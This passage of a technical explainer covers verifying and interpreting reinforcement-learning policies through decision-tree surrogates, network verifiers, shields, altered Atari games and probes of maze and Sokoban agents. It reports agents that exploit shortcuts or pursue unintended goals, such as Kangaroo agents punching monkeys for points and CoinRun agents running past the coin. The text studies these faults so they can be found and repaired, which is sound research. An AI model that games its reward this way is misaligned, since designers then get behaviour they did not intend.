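Squares are never negative, so V falls whenever the pendulum is away from its target. Sum-of-squares optimisation automatically searches for V and for a way to write the necessary inequalities using squares. In a nonlinear system, these inequalities usually hold only near the target, so the method also looks for the largest region where they do.

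Bastani and colleagues found that neither their cart-pole network nor the tree distilled from it was stable. They then distilled a new tree from a model-based controller, an iterative linear quadratic regulator, and applied the method to that tree. The result therefore concerns a surrogate of a planner, not of a neural network. The new tree had a single test, with a linear formula in each leaf. In 3.9 seconds, they proved that the cart and pole return to rest whenever all four state variables start within 0.03 of zero (about 1.7 degrees for the pole's angle). The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the dynamics.

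Robustness is easier to check because the check requires no model of the environment. A policy is robust at a state, to within ε, if changing every feature by up to ε never changes the action. In the four-cell world, the tree that tests x ≤ 1 tolerates an error of 0.5 in the top left cell, where x is 0.5. For a larger tree, a linear program finds the distance to each leaf with a different action, and the smallest distance gives ε. For the 769-node Pong tree, this took under 2.9 seconds per state, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 in the five states tested. The check took 36 to 40 seconds for the larger tree from plain DAgger. A robust action may still be wrong, so this check does not prove that the tree plays safely.

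### Checks on a driving program

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property for their racing programs. The first kind limits sudden changes: if engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 between steps. This is easy to check by hand with the formula shown earlier. The term with the coefficient 48.79 can contribute about 0.29, the term with 3.97 about 0.02, and the switch between the two target speeds about 0.16, for a total of roughly 0.48. A similar proof limits changes in steering to 0.11.

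The second kind of property bounds the commands. For normal sensor readings, acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03. This bound is of little use in the simulator, which clips commands to a much smaller range. Neither proof involves a model of the car, so neither shows that the car stays on the track.

### Five drones and a model checker

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal, tries to apply verification results for decision trees to the networks they imitate. In the paper's task, five drones have up to 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within 8 cells.

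Trees fitted to the drones' raw observations, each a list of 14 numbers, agreed with the networks on only 78.2 per cent of held-out examples. The researchers therefore designed 50 features and measured agreement as they added each group of features.

| Inputs to the trees | Action agreement |
|---|---|
| Raw observations | 78.2% |
| With spatial features, such as distance to the nearest target | 89.4% |
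| With communication features, such as messages received | 94.7% |
| With task features, such as time remaining | 97.9% |

Agreement also depended on the form of the messages. It was only about 85 or 86 per cent for networks that send lists of continuous numbers instead of one of 128 codes. A designer who plans to distil a network can therefore make distillation easier by choosing an architecture that sends discrete codes.

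The next step translates each tree into the input language of PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability of an event in a random process. PRISM needs a finite set of states, so every test must use whole numbers. For example, "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The resulting model draws starting positions at random and includes each leaf's error rate. If 94 per cent of the held-out examples in a leaf have the leaf's action, the model takes that action with probability 0.94 and another action otherwise.

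A model of all five drones would be too large, so PRISM analyzes two at a time, with the others represented by movement statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. Adding the collision probabilities of the ten pairs gives an upper limit on the chance of any collision, if those probabilities are right. The whole calculation takes 52 minutes.

The trees met 16 of 18 requirements. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and reported six of the same probabilities for them. The table shows those six, the remaining safety requirements and the second requirement the trees failed.

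| Event within an episode | Required | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| Drones always stay in contact | at least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
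| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Drones take on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% | – |

The three safety figures are within 0.6 percentage points of each other, but the probability of capturing all the targets differs by 4.4 points. Farooq and Iqbal explain the similar safety figures by where the trees and networks disagree. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occur when another drone is within two cells, while 68 per cent occur in crowded areas, where the messages matter most.

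The tree results are estimates, because the leaf probabilities and the behaviour of the other drones come from samples. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the method does not guarantee an upper limit on risk. Their worst-case calculation is also too optimistic. For seven drones, they allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in all. Adding this to the calculated collision risk of 0.41 per cent gives 2.09 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent limit, but they state that the total remains well below it.

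The simulations provide nearly all the evidence about the networks. The estimated collision risk from them is 0.2 per cent, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points, and this estimate does not depend on having built a tree.

### Why the result does not carry over to the network

A bound on the network's risk does follow from the tree's risk and the rate at which the two disagree. Suppose both policies start in the same state and meet the same random events. They follow the same path until the first state in which they choose different actions. The network can therefore fail in an episode where the tree succeeds only if they disagree at least once. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances of disagreeing at each step, so

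network's risk ≤ tree's risk + H × ε

where H is the number of steps and ε is the average disagreement rate over the steps of an episode. For the drones, H is 200 and ε is 0.021:

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.203

The bound exceeds 1, so it places no limit on the probability. Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous and rely on their simulations instead. The bound is also too low for a team, because ε measures the disagreement of only one drone. With five drones, any of which may be the first to disagree, the second term becomes 200 × 5 × 0.021 = 21.

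An agreement rate of 97.9 per cent still leaves an average of about four disagreements per drone in a full episode. If disagreements were independent, fewer than 2 per cent of full episodes would have none, even for a single drone. The bound assumes that any disagreement could lead to disaster. This is clearly too pessimistic here, but ruling out the worst case requires knowing what happens after a disagreement.

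To limit the added risk to one percentage point, ε would have to be at most 0.01/200 = 0.00005. For a single drone, this means at least 99.995 per cent agreement, or at most one disagreement in 20,000 decisions. For five drones, it means 99.999 per cent. Confirming the single-drone rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 60,000 independent samples without a disagreement. The study's test set had 20,000 samples, and successive states from an episode are not independent.

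A proof about a surrogate therefore applies to the surrogate in the modelled environment. It applies to a running system only if the surrogate controls that system and the model is accurate enough. The drone model, for instance, assumes that the drones start in random positions. Drones that start in a tight cluster may be much more likely to collide, and their operators would need to repeat the calculation for that start.

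### Verifying the network directly

If the network must stay in control, one option is to prove the property for the network itself. In 2018 this was often too slow. Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex, then a leading network verifier, to measure the robustness of a Pong network in five states. Four of the measurements took between 12 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Verma and colleagues did not try to verify their driving network, whose three largest layers had 600 units each, because Reluplex had been tested only on smaller networks.

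Most of the best current tools combine two techniques, bounding and splitting. Suppose a network computes

output = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

and the task is to prove that the output is never negative when x is between 0 and 1. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output is at least −0.5. This bound is too loose to prove the property. The tool therefore splits the range at 0.5. In the lower half, the second unit is always 0 and the output is at least 0. In the upper half, the first unit is at least 0.5 and the second at most 0.5, so the output is again at least 0. Real tools use tighter bounds and examine many pieces in parallel on graphics processors, but the number of pieces can still grow exponentially.

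*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports on the progress of these tools. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in the previous contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The table shows the best result on five sets of problems.

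| Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for small control systems | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a neural drone controller | 80 of 80 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers chosen to be difficult | 38 of 60 |

"Solved" means that the tool either proved the property or found a real counterexample. The aircraft networks have 300 units each, and their original verification took from seconds to days per problem, with some problems left unfinished. Three tools now solve every problem within a 116-second limit. The stability result is a clear advance on 2018, when Bastani and colleagues knew of no method for neural policies except exhaustive enumeration. The stability proof models the drone with a small neural network trained to approximate the real dynamics, so it depends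 on a model, as the tree proofs do.

Verifiers can also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, returned one such result, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, returned none. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

Most of these problems concern a single decision, such as whether any sensor reading within a certain range makes a robot drive towards an obstacle. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes such checks as the most mature kind. Scale and the need for a model of the environment still limit proofs about whole episodes, and this area has no standard benchmarks. A policy can pass a robustness check at every step and still reach an unsafe state because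 small errors build up.

Some tools can find a network's faults without a surrogate by mapping all the inputs for which the network chooses an unsafe action. For one small aircraft network in the survey, computing the exact map took 6,352 seconds. A probabilistic method found about 90 per cent of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent.

For single decisions by small networks, trees have therefore lost much of the advantage they had in 2018. They probably keep some of it over whole episodes, because their thresholds divide the state space exactly into regions with one action each. The mountain-car result supports this, since the related proofs König and colleagues cite, for a tree and for a neural controller, covered only 15 to 30 per cent of the permitted starts. But the CartPole proofs ran out of memory with only four state variables, so replacing a network with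 a tree does not remove the main difficulty of long episodes. A fair comparison would verify the same property for a network and its surrogate, with the same model and time limit.

### Shields and monitors

Another option is to let the network act and check its decisions as it runs. A monitor raises an alarm when the system approaches a dangerous state, and a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Farooq and Iqbal recommend monitoring in addition to their analysis, since conditions may differ from those in the model.

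A shield for the drones could let each one move only into a cell that no other drone occupies or could enter on the same step, and otherwise make it stay put. If all the drones start in different cells, no two can ever share one. This holds whatever the networks do, so the proof needs neither a surrogate nor a measure of agreement. It assumes that the shield knows every drone's position.

Shields are harder to build when stopping is not safe, as with a fast car or a walking robot. Marzari and colleagues note that shields have worked mainly in small, discrete problems. For continuous systems, engineers often use a barrier function to define a set of safe states and reject actions that would leave it. If a neural network has learned the barrier function, someone has to verify that network instead. A readable policy can also serve as the shield, with the neural policy in control the rest of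 the time. König and colleagues cite earlier work that does this by alternately training a neural policy and a verifiable symbolic one.

A shield also changes the policy's behaviour, so the return needs measuring again with the shield in place. For example, two drones trying to enter the same free cell from opposite sides would both wait forever under the rule above.

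## Reading the surrogate for shortcuts and wrong goals

A verifier can only check properties that someone has specified. Reading a surrogate can also reveal faults that nobody suspected, because its tests show which features affect its actions. One such fault is reliance on a shortcut, a cue that predicts success in training but is not what the task is about. A network with this fault earns a high return until conditions change, so its training score doesn't reveal the problem.

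### From a suspicious test to an experiment

A surrogate may differ from the network, so a suspicious test in a tree is only a reason to experiment on the network. The procedure is as follows.

1. Run the tree, count how often it uses each path, and list the features tested on the busiest paths.
2. Ask which of these features a good player would not need.
3. Find out what each suspicious feature stands in for, by measuring its correlation with the features that should matter.
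4. Change the environment so that the suspicious feature no longer carries this information. The changed task should be no harder than the original.
5. Run the original network in the changed environment without retraining it.
6. Check that the changed task is possible, by having people try it or by training a new agent on it.
7. If the network fails, remove the feature or change the reward, retrain, and repeat the test.

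### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found a shortcut in Pong by reading a decision tree. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) choose an action in three stages. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. A fixed set of functions then computes relations, such as the distance between two objects. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units chooses an action from these numbers. After training, the researchers distil this network into a decision tree.

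In the ordinary game, SCoBots averaged 17.2 points out of a possible 21, and a PPO network playing from pixels averaged 16.4. But in one state the researchers examined, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles, not the ball's position.

This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a short delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 0.996. An agent that stays level with its opponent is therefore nearly level with the ball. The researchers suggest the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable cue, since the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

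Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. For the pixel networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a sensible player. A map can show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not what the network uses it for.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged. The SCoBots, the pixel-based PPO networks and a deep Q-network all fell to about the level of random play.

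To repair the SCoBots, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These agents averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play when the opponent was hidden, since hiding it does not change their inputs. The score in the ordinary game is more informative because it shows that an agent can play well without knowing where its opponent is.

Adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent. It sped up early learning too. An agent early in training hit a winning shot about once every 820 steps, compared with once every 2,230 steps for random play.

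### What the altered game says about the pixel networks

The Pong tree imitated only the small network that received object features. The pixel networks had trained on the same game and might have learned the same shortcut, but the tree could not confirm that they had. The altered game tested this hypothesis.

Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test because it produces screens unlike any in training, and pixel networks can fail on unfamiliar screens for reasons unrelated to the opponent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that turning the player's boxer red in the game Boxing cut a PPO network's score from 99 to −1.

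*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test, called "lazy enemy", in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. Every object looks the same, but the opponent's height no longer follows the ball's while the ball is approaching the agent, which is when the agent needs to position its paddle. The average score of PPO networks fell from 16.0 to −12.6, while random play scored −20.1. PPO networks trained on the altered game from the start scored 18.1, so the game had not become too hard.

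This is good evidence that the original networks depended on the opponent's usual movement. It does not show that they compute the distance between the paddles, as the tree does.

Networks trained on Pong don't all have the same fault. In the later tests by Blüml and colleagues, a deep Q-network's score fell from 19 to −15 against the lazy enemy, but the score of a network trained with another algorithm, IMPALA, only fell from 9 to 6. A shortcut found in one agent's tree therefore has to be tested separately in each network.

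### Kangaroo and the wrong goal

An agent can also pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. Sometimes this happens even though the reward is right, because training does not distinguish the intended goal from another one. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues recount an example from the platform game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

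In Kangaroo, the problem is the reward rather than a misleading cue. The player is supposed to guide a mother kangaroo to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. But punching monkeys earns more points in total than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues added a reward for moving in the right direction along each floor and for climbing. SCoBots trained with this reward completed the level and averaged 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 without it. The pixel networks did not complete the level.

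A policy can have this fault and still score highly. Blüml and colleagues tested a PPO network that averaged 13,525 points in the ordinary game but scored 0 when they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. This made the route to the joey safe, and human players' average rose from 460 to 2,431. Removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them, so some loss was inevitable, but the score of zero shows that the network had not learned to collect the remaining points.

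Training a new agent on the safe version would have been a misleading check. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues found that PPO networks trained on it from the start also scored 0, although people could play it easily. With no monkeys to punch, the networks never came across a reward to learn from.

The tree mattered less in Kangaroo than in Pong, because anyone watching can see that the agent does not climb. The object features were more useful for the repair because the researchers could use the kangaroo's position to write the new reward.

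A repair can introduce another wrong goal. In Skiing, SCoBots that received an extra reward for approaching the flags learned to stop between them. The researchers added a reward for speed, and the average score rose to −6,530, compared with −23,004 for SCoBots without guidance and −4,336 for people.

### A wider test on simplified games

HackAtari alters a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. Blüml and colleagues used it to test networks trained with six deep reinforcement learning algorithms on 32 variations of 17 games. Most variations make the game easier or change only its appearance. This matters because a lower score on a harder game might reflect only the added difficulty.

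They measured each agent's performance change as

change = (altered score − original score) / original score

with both scores counted from what a random policy earns in the same version of the game. A change of −100 per cent means that the agent does no better than random play. In Pong, for example, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. A PPO network that falls from 18 to −15 therefore goes from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a change of −85 per cent.

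To check that the variations were simplifications, the researchers also tested 128 people on 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The table shows some of the results. The scores are averages that leave out the best and worst quarters of episodes.

| Game and change | PPO network | IMPALA network | People |
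|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| River Raid: shooting restricted | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Boxing: player turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |

All six algorithms did clearly worse on the variations overall. IMPALA held up best and still averaged above expert human level, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games used in the human study. People improved in 13 of those games, usually by a large margin. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where extra police cars chase the player, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze.

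The comparison somewhat favours people because they could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the networks could not. People were also much worse than the networks at several of the original games, so their scores had less room to fall. Neither difference explains why a network that can cross a busy road in Freeway fails when the traffic stops.

The tree-based SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of all the agents tested, at 20 per cent. Agents that received object features coped well with colour changes, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. Readable inputs therefore do not prevent shortcuts, as the Pong tree also showed.

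A drop in score after a game is altered shows that the network depends on something in the original game, but it doesn't always show what. In Frostbite, for instance, the network may have memorised the timing of its jumps, or it may fail because the screen looks unfamiliar. A researcher can use a tree to identify a specific cue the network may rely on, then change only that cue.

HackAtari can alter only what a game keeps in its memory, so it can remove Kangaroo's monkeys but cannot move the ladders. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly, for example to move the ladders or penalise punching. PPO networks trained on 15 of the rewritten games again tended to do worse on altered versions, and agents found the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist as in the original games. The rewritten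 games also run much faster. Training for 100 million steps takes less than an hour from pixels and less than 17 minutes from object features, so a researcher can find a fault, retrain and test again in a day.

HackAtari's variations are also becoming a standard test of generalisation. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to evaluate agents trained on 13 games. Blüml and colleagues warn that as such a benchmark becomes popular, developers may produce agents that handle its particular changes but still fail on others.

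### Faults that the tree does not show

A decision tree cannot show faults in the program that supplies its features. The SCoBots in the Pong study received object positions from the game's memory. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) replaced these positions with the output of a learned object detector. The detector often missed the ball in Pong, and in Skiing it mistook many trees on the slope for the player. A rule about the distance from the player to a flag looks sensible to a reader, but it is useless if the detector has labelled a tree as the player.

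The next table shows average scores with true and detected positions. The researchers distilled the networks into sets of if-then rules instead of decision trees. For each game, the figures come from the set-up whose rules scored highest with detected positions.

| Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, true positions | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, true positions | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, detected positions | 16.8 | 65.0 |
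| Rules, detected positions | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Boxing, most of the loss came from the detector, so someone reading the rules would look for the fault in the wrong place. Each average covers only five episodes, but the difference in Boxing is large.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss, because the procedure starts with the most used paths and pruning may already have removed the least used ones. It helps to read the unpruned tree and to rank paths by how bad a wrong action would be as well as by how often they are used.

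A tree that receives only positions also could not reveal that the Boxing networks depended on the player's colour. Some cues are hard to guess. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields three pixels to the right cut a deep Q-network's score from 4,173 to 475, although people did slightly better after the same change.

The tree may not test the feature the network relies on, even when that feature is among its inputs. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are so closely correlated that either one predicts the network's action almost equally well. If the network relies on the paddle, CART might still split on the ball, and the tree would look sensible. A tree without suspicious tests therefore doesn't prove that the network is free of shortcuts. It is safer to look for features that are strongly correlated with the ones the tree tests, and to break those correlations in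 the environment too.

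## Judging what the surrogate says about the network's inner workings

Altering a game can show which cues a network depends on, but not how the network turns those cues into an action. A surrogate cannot show this by itself either, because researchers fit it to the network's inputs and outputs, which many different computations share. Saulières writes that interpretable policies make an agent's reasoning transparent, which is true if the readable policy is the one that runs. If the network runs instead, the surrogate gives only a behavioural explanation, which describes which actions follow which inputs. A mechanistic explanation describes the computation inside the network, and researchers test it by changing internal activations or weights.

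### Two agents with the same tree

Imagine seven rooms in a ring, numbered 0 to 6, with a door between each pair of neighbours. The goal is room 0. At each step an agent observes its room number and any locked doors, then moves up or down one room. Going up from room 6 leads to room 0. No door is locked during training.

One agent looks up its room in a table of six actions. The other stores a map of the rooms and doors and searches it for the shortest open route. Both go down from rooms 1, 2 and 3 and up from rooms 4, 5 and 6. Distillation gives the same tree for both: if the room number is at most 3, go down; otherwise, go up. The tree matches both agents in every training state.

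| Change | Agent with a table | Agent that plans |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the door between rooms 1 and 2, and start in room 2 | Keeps trying the locked door | Goes up and reaches the goal in five moves |
| Reverse the table's entry for room 2, or delete the door between rooms 1 and 2 from the map | Acts differently in room 2 only | Acts differently in rooms 2 and 3 |

With the door locked, the tree still outputs "down" in room 2, which correctly predicts the first agent's action but not the second's. The tree gives no prediction for the second change because no part of it corresponds to a table entry or a door on a map.

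Collecting data with locked doors would distinguish these two agents, but not every such pair. The seven doors can be open or locked in 128 combinations, so a table with 128 × 6 = 768 entries could match the planner in all of them. Distinguishing that table from the planner would require changing something inside the agents.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) qualifies this argument. It proves that an agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and it gives an algorithm that recovers the model from the policy alone. Behaviour can therefore reveal what information a very general agent has, but not how the agent uses it. A huge table with the right action for every room, goal and set of locked doors would meet the theorem's conditions without any search. The theorem also does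 not cover an agent with a single goal, such as balancing a pole.

### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

The argument does not seem to apply to a surrogate that matches the network on every possible input. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows how to rewrite fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks as exactly equivalent trees, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feedforward ReLU networks. Orfanos and Lelis used the same idea to obtain programs from very small networks.

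Take an invented network with inputs x and y and three hidden units, the third of which depends on the first two:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, y)

h₃ = max(0, 2h₁ − h₂ − 1)

The tree first tests whether each unit in the first layer is on. These tests determine whether h₁ is x or 0 and whether h₂ is y or 0, so the test for the third unit becomes a test on the inputs.

| Is x > 0? | Is y > 0? | Test for the third unit |
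|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2x − y − 1 > 0 |
| yes | no | 2x − 1 > 0 |
| no | yes | −y − 1 > 0, which is never true here |
| no | no | −1 > 0, which is never true |

Each leaf then holds a single linear formula in x and y, as in Orfanos and Lelis's programs.

Each hidden unit can double the number of leaves, so d units give up to 2ᵈ. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 units gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion. The CartPole network, with two such layers, would give 2¹²⁸. Smooth activation functions need infinitely many branches, and Aytekin concedes that this may not be a useful result.

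But many branches are impossible, including two of the eight in the example. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Removing the impossible branches reduced its tree from 16 leaves to five. The smaller tree is easy to read and reveals faults in the network. The boundaries are not symmetric around zero, although x² is. For x above 1, the network computes 3.47x − 2.83, so at x = 10 it would give about 32 instead of 100.

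In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) avoid impossible branches by checking each branch with a linear program before creating it. They prove that the tree's size then grows only polynomially with layer width if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed. Their method converted each of their small CartPole and mountain-car controllers in under a minute. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for mountain car, and up to twice as fast for CartPole. But the exponent in their bound on the tree's size includes the number of inputs, and a network that plays from pixels has thousands. Even for the CartPole network with two layers of 64 units, the bound is about 2 × 10¹² nodes, leaving out constants.

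A small tree can match a network's actions exactly without describing how the network computes them. Chang and colleagues give an example of a network with one hidden unit, max(0, x), that takes action 1 if x is at most 0.001 and action 3 otherwise. Their conversion produces a tree with two tests, x ≤ 0 and then x ≤ 0.001. The first test marks the point where the hidden unit switches on, although the action is the same on either side of it. A tree with only the second test would also match the network exactly, but it would contain no trace of the hidden unit. The longer tree is informative about the mechanism because Chang and colleagues built it from the weights, not because it matches the network's actions.

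A tree built from the weights also hides how the network is organised, even though it predicts every action exactly. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M units can represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the branches share parameters. Unfolding the network removes this sharing, so the third unit in the invented network becomes four separate tests, and nothing in the tree marks them as the same unit. The tree also does not show whether that unit represents a distance, a goal or a planned move.

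### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, much like the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin.

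The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour by fitting a simple statistical model to about 5,000 mazes where it has to choose between the two destinations. The model predicted the agent's choice from three distances and was right in 82.4 per cent of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent responds to cheese that looks close.

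They then examined the 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze, and in 11 of them the high activations follow the cheese. To test whether the network uses these 11 channels, the researchers ran it on one maze while replacing their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the agent's most probable action at the decision point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11 per cent, so the channels also carry a little information besides the cheese's location.

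Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, but the control was only partial. On a measure of how readily the agent takes the direct path to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 channels scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking its location.

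A surrogate could have matched or improved on the behavioural model, but it could not have located the cheese signal, shown that the network stores it redundantly, or identified which activation to edit.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Some networks play it well although they were trained without a model of the rules or a search procedure. Their internal state is a stack of grids that match the board, and they update it several times before each move. Showing such a network the first position ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7 per cent, which suggests that it uses the extra time to plan. An ordinary decision tree cannot reproduce this, because it gives the same output however often it receives the same observation.

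Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would also push a box off it, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes trained on the visible board. When the agent had to wait five steps, the plans read from its activations became more accurate.

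To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the longer route, with results for vectors from untrained probes in brackets.

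| Layer | Agent's own route | Route of a box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The results for untrained probes varied widely, so the evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer. Bush and colleagues also saw plans grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, as in bidirectional search, but their evidence for this was a set of examples.

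Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism for planning in a similar network. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that hold planned paths. A typical path channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 per cent.

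The weights between the channels extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete, the more active one suppresses the other. The agent favours short routes mainly because they join up sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. The main features recurred in four other trained networks, but 21 channels remain unexplained.

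Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the earlier probes had put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. To compare the two approaches, they tried to force the agent to take a chosen alternative action. For box movements, editing the path channels succeeded in 86.3 per cent of cases and using the probes' vectors succeeded in 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. A probe is a kind of surrogate, fitted to activations instead of observations, and it can go wrong in the same way by relying on correlated inputs. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes probes, which mainly show that information is present, from interventions, which show that the network uses it.

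AI agents can now do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of agents without web access a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8 per cent of the original study's 11 main findings. They did best with probes and worse with interventions, and they missed the bidirectional search. The original study may have been in the underlying models' training data, but other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2 per cent of the findings.

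Finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict how the network will act. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned priors override look-ahead. Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead would mispredict some of its moves, so an account of a network's inner workings should also be checked against its behaviour.

### Using a surrogate as a hypothesis about the mechanism

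If we treat a surrogate's intermediate steps as claims about the network, we can test them against the network's internals. Suppose a driving program computes two yes-or-no variables, "obstacle near" and "light red", and brakes if either is true. In scene A the road is clear, and in scene B there is an obstacle. The light is green in both.

1. Run the program on scene A, but copy "obstacle near" from scene B. It brakes.
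2. Run it on scene A again, but copy "light red" from scene B. It drives on, because the light is green in both scenes.
3. Find the activations in the network that seem to hold each variable, and make the same two swaps there.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of scenes, and count how often the network's action matches the program's.

This procedure is an interchange intervention. A network that reacts to the picture as a whole, without separate signals for obstacles and lights, should fail the test even if the program predicts every action the network takes without the intervention.

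Another option is to fit the surrogate to the network's internal signals. A tree for the Sokoban agent could take the labelled path channels as its inputs, with rules such as "if the rightward channel is the most active at the box's square, push right". Researchers could then test the rule directly by editing a channel. The tree would explain how the network turns a plan into a move, but not how it forms the plan.

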